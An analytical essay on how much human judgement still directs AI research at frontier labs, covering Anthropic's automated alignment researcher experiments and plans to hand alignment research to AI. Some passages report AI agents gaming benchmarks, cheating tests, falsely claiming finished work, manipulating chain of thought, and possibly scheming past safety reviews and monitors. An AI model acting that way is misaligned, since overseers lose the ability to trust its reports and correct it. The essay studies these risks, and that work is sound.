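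A decision to stop one project can start others. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop as researchers found other uses for the capacity. The total would be the same whether they chose these uses carefully or ran whatever was ready.

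Researchers' views partly support the claim that people still supply the important ideas. Those interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said OpenAI's agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas.

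In a survey, 101 people said what share of their team they would hypothetically give up in return for three months with frontier agents. The median answer was 40%, according to The Rundown AI. After such a trade, fewer people would get more work done, and each would have more to decide.

### What an intervention changes

In the first seven months of 2026, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In those cases they did more than approve a finished result, but the amount of thought involved in redirecting an agent can vary widely.

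Correcting an agent's execution and reconsidering an essential decision each count as one intervention. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare two training methods. Partway through, the researcher might notice that the agent is using last month's copy of the data and tell it to use the new one, which corrects the execution without changing the aim of the study. Or the researcher might reconsider an essential decision, the choice of test, after seeing that both methods score 97% and realising that the test is too easy to tell them apart, and choose a harder one.

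The figure covers only successful tasks, so it may leave out the most thoughtful interventions. A researcher who realises halfway through that the comparison is pointless may stop it before the agent finishes. The classifier would presumably record a failure or an uncertain outcome, although the researcher's decision is exactly the kind that would support the first claim. If agents keep improving, corrections to execution should become rarer. A falling intervention rate would then be good news as long as people still reconsidered the aim as often as before, but a single total cannot show whether they did.

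Google DeepMind's figure raises the same difficulty. In October 2026 the company reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But "steer or contribute" could mean anything from deciding to abandon a method to fixing one line of code.

Decisions that nobody steered may also become harder to find. Researchers can sometimes find them in an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September that this record is becoming less reliable. Kahn reports that advanced models can manipulate this reasoning and can now complete some complex tasks without writing any down.

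### Supervising work that people no longer practise

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 about how their work had changed, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. About half of the respondents answered messages posted in company channels, and the rest came from 207 people whom the researchers contacted individually, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* also asked for respondents' names, which may have discouraged criticism of the company's product.

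Staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. They described working closely with Claude and checking its output, especially when the stakes were high. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a light check, so it is unclear how much they could actually delegate. They were also using Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which were much weaker than today's models.

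The interviews support the first claim. Staff tended to delegate work that was easy to verify, and consistently kept high-level thinking and decisions that required "taste" for themselves. One researcher ran many copies of Claude to explore different approaches to a problem, and compared this to having "a million horses" instead of a faster car. If the researcher compared the results before choosing, the agents increased the number of options a person weighed, which is one of the measurements that would favour the bottleneck argument.

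But the work people gave Claude was changing. Design and planning rose from 1% of Claude Code use in February 2025 to 10% in August, though these shares do not measure how much planning people did themselves. The longest run of actions that Claude took without human input grew from about 10 to 21, while messages from people fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per transcript. Better models need less correction, so successful automation would produce some of this change. The change also means that more choices took effect between one human message and the next.

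One engineer compared learning to trust AI to using Google Maps, first for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. When the app suggests a different way, the engineer takes it and will "just trust that it considered all options". This is sensible for a commute, because the app is usually right and a mistake adds a few minutes. But a researcher who trusts AI in this way to choose a method approves its choice without seeing the alternatives.

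Staff were also concerned about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. One employee worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to do the work alone. Another explained that someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, but learns how the system works along the way, and that people miss out on this learning when Claude goes straight to the problem.

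Bainbridge had a similar worry about plant operators who had never run the plant manually. A senior engineer at Anthropic used AI mostly when they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by doing the work "the hard way". A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", a problem only someone with experience would have recognised.

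Not everybody was worried. Some staff thought that exploring ideas faster had taught them more, and one said they had lost skills but no longer needed them. Others occasionally did a task without Claude to stay in practice. People are poor judges of their own skill, but these impressions deserve some weight because the respondents had given their names to the company that makes Claude and had little to gain from describing its drawbacks.

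Anthropic could not tell where its staff's saved time went. For most kinds of tasks, people reported spending somewhat less time and producing considerably more, which suggests that much of the saving went into extra output. Some spent more time than before, often because they had to repair Claude's code or work out what it did. One person estimated that reviewing and revising code had come to make up more than 70% of their job, so they still paid close attention to code after delegating the writing of it.

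### Fewer questions for colleagues

Agents have also changed whom researchers ask for help. At OpenAI, posts fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers seek technical support, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where those requests went instead. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting noticed falling attendance, and one ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

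Automation freed that team's attention, because the team no longer has to explain the same fault to one researcher after another. An Anthropic employee described a similar benefit for the person asking for help, saying that Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80%, but that they still took the crucial 20% to colleagues. If this is typical, the remaining conversations should be the more valuable ones.

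However, people don't always know which questions are important, and a technical question sometimes prompts a colleague to notice an essential decision. A researcher whose program keeps crashing on a certain dataset might show the error to a colleague, who mentions that the team gave up on that dataset because a quarter of its labels were wrong. An agent might simply fix the crash. It could also discover the bad labels, particularly if somebody had documented them, but the researcher did not ask about them and may never find out.

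About half of the staff interviewed at Anthropic said their collaboration with colleagues had not changed. Others worked more with Claude than with any colleague. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but acknowledged that they got better answers and learned faster. Neither company has shown that fewer conversations led to worse research.

### When Claude leads

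Anthropic's September 2026 update, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covers how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. By August, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

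The index counts an AI as leading a task when it reaches level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where the AI makes the choices and a person supervises. The figure suggests that in six months Claude went from making the choices in almost none of this work to making many of them in about a quarter of it, while people corrected and approved what it did. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

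The index relies heavily on Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, messages and documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The rating may not reflect anything that was never written down, such as a conversation in which two researchers rejected Claude's plan.

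The index also weights tasks by the human working time they involve, which makes it a poor measure of who makes the essential decisions. Suppose three people spend an hour choosing which of two ideas to develop, and the development takes 300 hours of work. If Claude took over the choice and left the rest to people, the index would hardly change, because the choice accounts for only about 1% of the working time, yet Claude would have decided what the project was about.

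Anthropic's oversight figures show how selective human review has to be at this scale. In August its agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic system that looks for dangerous actions blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. People see the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000. Concentrating human attention on the worst cases is reasonable for security, but an agent that picked a weak measure of success would have done nothing dangerous, so the first system would not be expected to block it.

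The non-profit METR has studied one consequence of this delegation, the faster improvement of AI models, by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic and interviewing roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier pace, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

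If the estimate is right, and the number of decisions grows with the pace of progress, Anthropic's researchers face nearly twice as many in the same time. The bottleneck argument implies that a shortage of judgement should then start to slow the work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Researchers may be keeping up with the extra decisions, or letting more of them pass without much thought. METR's benchmarks cannot distinguish between these possibilities because they consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. A model can improve on such tasks whether or not anyone has considered if they are the right ones to improve on.

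## Automated alignment researchers: what people decided and what the agents decided

Researchers at Anthropic ran two experiments in 2026 in which agents did alignment research. They published the rules they set for the agents as well as the results, which makes it easier to see who decided what.

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents had outperformed people on an open alignment problem. They wanted to free researchers' attention. They argue that alignment research has more promising directions than people to pursue them, so working on well-specified problems leaves researchers less time for vaguer, riskier ideas that need human judgement more.

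The problem was how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can teach it. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher labels examples, such as which of two chatbot replies is better, and gets some of them wrong. A good method lets the strong student learn from the labels without copying the mistakes. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

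performance gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the teacher's accuracy, S is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and C is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 75% after learning from the teacher has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

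Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work. They cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour for each agent. The comparison is uneven because the agents were free to invent new methods rather than tune existing ones.

### A problem that suited the agents

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team deliberately chose a problem with a single, objective measure of success. People also chose the two models and built the datasets. They had prepared tasks in chat, mathematics and coding, but let the agents search only on chat, because on the other two the agents found ways to score well without learning from the teacher. Automation is supposed to free people to notice when a measure is failing and change the design, as the researchers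 did here.

Each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as studying the model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. Nine agents without these directions soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. In early trials, agents did worse with more detailed guidance, whether it was a fixed sequence of steps prescribed by the researchers or a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

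The researchers tried two of the agents' best methods on the other tasks. One recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of drawing out the model's judgements was too simple, but they also found that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents work with. The 0.97 is therefore a result about two small models and one kind of data, which people chose partly so that experiments would run quickly.

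### Ten failures and a search loop

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents tried to reduce ten failures, each in an open model with two to seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The failures were sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty.

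For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published literature. Five more, running Claude Opus 4.8, then searched in parallel for a training method. Each agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, ranked a few methods and wrote a short paper about the one it ranked highest. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, which went on the leaderboard for the other agents to build on. The agent repeated this process until 48 hours had passed or scores had stopped rising.

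The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all, and Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% in which they found cheating.

For each failure, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents to test whether a method had fixed the failure or only raised the scores. Some of these held-out tests were more demanding than others, as four of them show.

| Failure | What the agents tried to improve | Held-out test |
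|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Resistance to three kinds of disguised request | A different kind of disguise and a different way of grading |
| Prompt injection | Resistance to hidden instructions in text | A model using tools, where the instructions arrive through them |
| Power seeking | Behaviour in a set of text games, and on a second benchmark | Other games from the same collection |
| Privacy violations | Handling of personal information in several settings | Cases under one regulation, the EU's GDPR |

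The highest-scoring method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods reduced nearly every failure in audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the response. The audits used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles, so they could have the same blind spots as the Claude agents that devised the methods.

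In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Within 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the score on this same audit, which covers only these ten failures.

### What people fixed before the search began

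Chen and colleagues made five choices that the agents could not change:

- They chose the failures, picking ones that researchers had studied widely and that a deployed model might plausibly show.
- They chose three to five benchmarks to score each failure, and the held-out test.
- They wrote the rule that combined the benchmark scores into one number.
- They set a capability check, which rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions.
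- They prohibited training on benchmark data, or on answers written by the agents themselves or by any larger model.

People checked each benchmark before accepting it, reading about 25 of its test items and 25 of a model's answers to make sure that the labels were right and that the test brought out the failure instead of confusing the model. With at least four benchmarks for each of ten failures, that comes to roughly 2,000 or more items and answers. This is good evidence that people can delegate a search and still examine the measure carefully, at least when the measure is the subject of their study.

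The size of the capability check was a practical detail, but it helped settle an essential decision about how much loss of ability to accept. The instruction-following test used 200 prompts so that the whole check could run in minutes. With so few prompts, sampling error is large, so the check rejected a method only if the model's score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The reported methods reduced instruction-following on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but all of them passed. Because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a test with 400 prompts would have caught drops of about 8 or 9 points, and those five methods would probably have failed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not establish that ability is unchanged.

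Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, on Anthropic's blog, that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". They were contrasting their problems with fuzzy tasks, on which Bowkis and colleagues think automated research could mislead people into trusting an unsafe model. The paper refers instead to benchmarks specified in advance, which is more accurate because fallible people specified them.

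### How the scoring rule picks a winner

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured a method's gain as a share of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined the gains with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the root (the cube root for three benchmarks). The table compares two invented methods.

| | Gains on three benchmarks | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
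|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Method B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Method A has the higher ordinary average, but Method B has the higher geometric mean. If A had made no gain on the third benchmark, its geometric mean would be zero. Chen and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that a method would have to improve on every benchmark, which makes sense if all three measure the same failure equally well. But if the third benchmark were poor, the better method would lose because of a fault in the test.

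The scoring rule also affects what people propose. One of the study's human researchers, who worked on deception, avoided a common training technique partly because it sometimes makes behaviour worse, and a decline on a single benchmark would have reduced the whole score to zero. If the score had been an ordinary average, the researcher might have taken the risk.

The agents proposed methods, and a formula mostly determined which ones were selected. By choosing the formula, people had largely made the selection before seeing any of the options. This arrangement doesn't quite fit any of the four ways of making a decision described at the start.

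Somebody also has to decide how many benchmarks to combine, because a laboratory that uses only one might wrongly conclude that it has solved the problem. When agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model 12% worse on a third. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, and each team optimised a different benchmark. Every team raised its score on its own benchmark, but on average the winning methods made almost no difference on benchmarks they had not been optimised for.

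The researchers changed the formula when they asked agents to reduce ten failures at once in two larger models. Several failures were already rare, so the original rule would often have given a score of zero. The new rule takes the geometric mean of only the gains above zero, then multiplies it by the share of failures that improved. Under this rule, a slight improvement on one more failure can lower the total. With three failures, gains of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 score 0.53, but gains of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 score 0.40. This effect probably did little harm, since nine of the ten best accepted submissions for the smaller of the two models improved all ten failures.

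A limit on refusals mattered much more. A model can look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones, so the researchers rejected any submission that refused measurably more than the original model. For the smaller model, the highest-scoring submission got 48.0, but the best accepted one got only 21.6 because every submission above it failed the refusal check. On a 1-to-10 scale of excessive refusal, the top submission averaged 1.9 and the original model 1.0. A company willing to tolerate that much extra refusal would have chosen a different winner. How much helpfulness to give up for safety is a value judgement, and here people made it before they knew how it would affect the results.

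Higher benchmark scores did not always mean safer models, either. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in the audits, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. On prompt injection, a middling method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. Chen and colleagues draw no firm conclusion because they audited only four methods for each failure. But if the pattern is common, the agents spent much of their time on improvements that the audits could not detect. The decision to continue depended on the benchmark scores, which were still rising.

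### Thirty ideas from people

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and could use AI to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

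Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while people closed 20%. But the 85% is an average of the best results from several runs, one of which made more than 150 attempts, and the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals. Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. That was a severe disadvantage under the scoring rule, which gave an idea zero if even one benchmark failed to improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. An agent with the same result could check which benchmark had not improved and try again.

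The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 for each failure, so some of it is luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The audits don't have this problem because nobody used them to choose the winning methods.

The researchers think the result supports a division of labour in which people would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would find promising methods, and people would refine them. Using agents for the search is also cheaper, since each uses about $4 of AI an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. But the study did not test whether people can improve on the methods the agents find.

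### Starting from a person's idea

Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs, each from one of the 30 human ideas, and compared them with 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully before changing it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. Both groups reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced people to find good methods.

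This finding is narrower than it sounds because every agent had read the same literature survey. Even the runs without a person's idea began with many ideas that people had published. Chen and colleagues therefore say that they were not testing whether human ideas help. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared a core mechanism. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, and both proposals cited the same earlier paper on the technique. An agent gains little when a person suggests an idea that it can already find in the survey.

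The survey may also explain why starting directions helped in April but not in August. In April the agents began with some existing methods and no survey, and the directions kept them from all trying the same thing. In August, Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks. The search was more varied at first, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. The August agents also used a newer model, so the survey may not be the reason.

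People chose the failures, the benchmarks and the scoring rule for both groups. The comparison suggests that once those are in place, a person adds little by choosing the training method, but it did not test what happens when agents choose what to measure.

### Papers written before the results

The agents produced more methods than anyone could check by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues required a short paper for each one before training began. The paper had to explain why the failure occurs and why the method should help, cite at least five earlier works, and describe the training objective, data and settings. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way or if the paper left out anything needed to repeat the work. The system then froze the text so no agent could change its reasoning to fit the result.

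This addresses a weakness in the AI-written studies that Luo and colleagues examined, where agents sometimes used only part of the data without saying so. Readers of the August papers have reason to believe the description matches the code, though the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. Freezing the text does not prevent selection among many attempts. If an agent writes 30 confident papers and one method succeeds, the paper on that method will look like a correct prediction. Readers need to know about the other 29, which the leaderboard records.

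The papers disclose more choices than they explain. The paper on the best deception method reports using 280 questions to find out what the model believed, 16 capital cities and 8 currencies to construct false statements, and a learning rate of 0.00005. It does not explain why it used 280 questions, and some settings, such as how often to repeat certain examples, appear only in the code. The agent ranked several methods before choosing this one, but the paper's required sections do not include the methods it passed over. Readers can therefore see what the agent decided but cannot weigh the alternatives.

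Somebody also has to read the papers. Reading all 1,601 at ten minutes each would take 267 hours, or almost seven working weeks. Reading only the ten winners would take less than two hours, but the reader would learn little about what the agents had neglected.

Chen and colleagues had AI models sort the papers by method instead, which revealed a pattern that couldn't be seen in any single paper. Of the proposals on sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one line of published work. Of those on power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer good answers to bad ones. The agents had in effect settled on one approach to each problem, and a person who knows this can decide whether to make them try others.

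The researchers tried this for these two failures by having another model reject any proposal that was not surprising enough. The benchmark scores stayed as good or improved. In the audits, the more unusual method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

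## Plans to hand alignment research to AI, and the judgements they leave to people

In Anthropic's experiments, people decided what to measure and agents searched for methods that scored well. Under the plans that led to such experiments, AI would eventually do most alignment research, including deciding what to measure, and people would judge what it produced.

Jan Leike proposed a version of this in 2022, when he led alignment research at OpenAI. He argued that people need not solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could build a "minimal viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Here it would be an AI system capable and trustworthy enough to help align more powerful later systems. Like Wen and colleagues after him, Leike thought the field was short of people rather than ideas, and he expected automation to let companies turn computing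 power into progress.

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes a future in which researchers spend more and more of their effort reviewing AI systems' work instead of producing their own. The company hoped to hand over almost all of the intellectual labour. This is the most ambitious form of the first claim, in which AI proposes and people select. The plan depends on OpenAI's belief that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it".

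### Why judging research might be easier than doing it

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* is Leike's fullest defence of his belief that evaluating work is easier than producing it. He noted that football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and companies spend far less time judging employees than the employees spend working. His most relevant example is an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. Leike estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

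Much of that 77% agreement could arise by chance. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree on about 62.5% of them, mostly by rejecting the same papers. At 77% agreement, each committee would reject 46% of the papers that the other accepted. Reviewers can evidently learn something about a paper's quality in 12 hours, but they often disagree about which papers are good, and even when they agree, they could both be wrong.

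Leike acknowledged exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell whether a pill contains what the label claims without laboratory equipment, so many poor products are sold. Evaluation is also harder when somebody has hidden the flaw. For example, malicious code that controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger activates. A reviewer who has never heard of this technique will miss it. And if code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it may be quicker than finding what is wrong with it.

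He also argued that if people cannot recognise good alignment research, human researchers have a problem too, because whoever found a solution could not convince anyone else to use it. This is a fair reply to someone who would rather leave the work to people, but it does not show that people can judge an AI system's research as well as they judge a colleague's.

### What became of Superalignment

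OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) turned the idea into a programme. Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever would lead a team that aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI would then use vast computing power to scale up the work and align superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. The company aimed to do this within four years, by July 2027, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

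AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes OpenAI's plan as building a trustworthy AI researcher and then using it to "solve the rest of the problem". The AI would do much of the work, but people would still make two important decisions. They would decide whether their tests caught the worst cases of misalignment, which they would check by training some models to be misaligned on purpose. They would also decide when the problem was solved, and OpenAI said a solution had to include evidence and arguments that convinced other researchers.

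The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One said that nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

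OpenAI ended the programme before it had an automated researcher, so nobody learned whether people could judge such a system's work. In December 2023, the team published a study of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, the problem that Wen and colleagues later gave to agents. The alignment researchers never controlled one of the plan's essential decisions, how much computing power to spend on it.

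### Research that experiments can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up Leike's idea and asks what people would have to be able to evaluate. He uses "alignment MVP" for AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He distinguishes this from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer do anything meaningful to ensure that the research is safe or good. Before hand-off, people might read the work as it comes in and intervene only when they see a problem. That would avoid slowing the research, but it is close to the monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not keep up for long.

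Carlsmith explains why an AI system's research may be harder to judge than a colleague's. People evaluate research partly by examining it and partly by considering how it was produced. Someone deciding whether to trust a textbook on string theory could work through the arguments, or rely on peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Researchers usually have good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to find the right answer and not just one that will get past a reviewer. They have less evidence of this for an AI system, so they have to rely more on examining the work.

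How well they can do that depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith distinguishes three.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Whether a score improved | Making a model less sycophantic on a benchmark |
| "Normal science" | Whether an explanation fits the data and predicts new results | Finding out why training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere |
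| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing about it | Working out whether all the evidence together makes a model safe enough to use |

Carlsmith puts mathematics under normal science because people have reliable ways to check proofs, even without a program like Lean. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense either, because physicists could test its predictions. The classification depends on whether a test is available when somebody has to evaluate the work. He thinks people have a good record of judging empirical science and a fairly weak one in philosophy, political debate and forecasting the distant future, where disagreements can last for centuries.

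He proposes automating empirical research first and using a great deal of it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For instance, agents could run thousands of experiments on debate, in which one AI system argues for the true answer to a question and another for a false one, to see which rules lead an uninformed judge to the truth. A company could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who had missed them could find them with AI's help.

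Other experiments would study whether good behaviour carries over to harder work. If people can check problems at the first and second levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a model on the first and test it on the second, which gives some evidence about the third.

Carlsmith argues that people could build an AI system that does conceptual research without first doing much of that research themselves, just as they would not have to do much physics to build one that could automate physics. But he accepts that deciding whether the system is safe would still be partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk.

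Most of these experiments use questions whose answers somebody already knows. People would also have to judge, without a decisive test, whether a method that works on these questions will work on questions without known answers, which is itself a conceptual question. If the plan succeeded, it would concentrate human attention on a few judgements of this kind. Carlsmith does not assume that it will succeed, and warns that a lack of time, staff or computing power could make it fail, as happened to Superalignment.

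### Judgement calls inside routine tasks

In May 2026 Bowkis and colleagues argued that such plans could fail even if no agent tried to sabotage them. They imagine a series of agents, each helping people study its successor. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is too optimistic, the company may use a dangerous agent to help assess the one after it.

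In the early rounds, people keep most of the essential decisions. They choose the targets and research directions, judge how far the results apply outside the experiments, and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Like automated red teaming, the agents' tasks involve many judgement calls, even though they seem well defined. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, and the model under test could see the name and realise it was being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Whoever interpreted the results would then make an essential decision without knowing that the file name had spoiled the evidence.

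In later rounds, agents invent new lines of research and new measures, and they increasingly write the safety assessments too. Bowkis and colleagues compare the people at this stage to a funding body. These people evaluate the results, give general direction and allocate resources. A funding body may think carefully about which projects to support and still know little about the choices made within each one. Leike wrote that the people who make research funding decisions are typically not experts, that they have few tools for telling good research from bad, and that researchers are known to chase measures such as citation counts.

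The consequences of a bad measure also grow. Wen and colleagues' agents tried to raise a score called "performance gap recovered", which people had invented and could examine before the search began. If agents invent the next measure and nobody notices a flaw in it, every study that uses the measure will have the same flaw.

### The errors that survive review

The mistakes that remain after review are mostly ones the reviewers cannot see. Training can make this worse if a company rewards agents for research that reviewers approve of, because the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch and have no such reason to avoid the others.

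Suppose the agents' papers contain 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Reviewers find 50 errors and miss 50. After more training on the reviewers' feedback, the agents make only 10 obvious errors but still make 50 subtle ones. Reviewers now find 14 and miss 46. They find 72% fewer errors, so the agents seem far more reliable, but only 8% fewer errors get through. A company that watched only its reviewers' rejection rate would seem to have good reason to review less.

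Bowkis and colleagues also expect difficulties because agents make mistakes that people would not, as with the filename, and can produce so many papers that reviewers have to hurry. Eventually, some of the agents' arguments may be too difficult for anyone to follow. Models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both models, and people can still catch many of these errors fairly easily.

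*Preparing for Automated Alignment* raises the related worry that handing research to near-human-level AI might go well at first and make people complacent. Parasuraman's participants became complacent after about twenty minutes, and a research programme might run smoothly for months, giving people much longer to become complacent.

Science usually recovers from mistakes that reviewers miss. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but experiments and Einstein's theory later led physicists to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, explains this as a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. A developer who wants AI to make money could test it with pretend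 money, then real money, then a whole company. Each step is riskier and more informative, but the developer can usually survive a failure. The direct test of alignment would be to release a superintelligent system, and people might not survive a failure.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. The risk looks small if the papers are treated as independent, but they might all assume the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, the risk is much higher.

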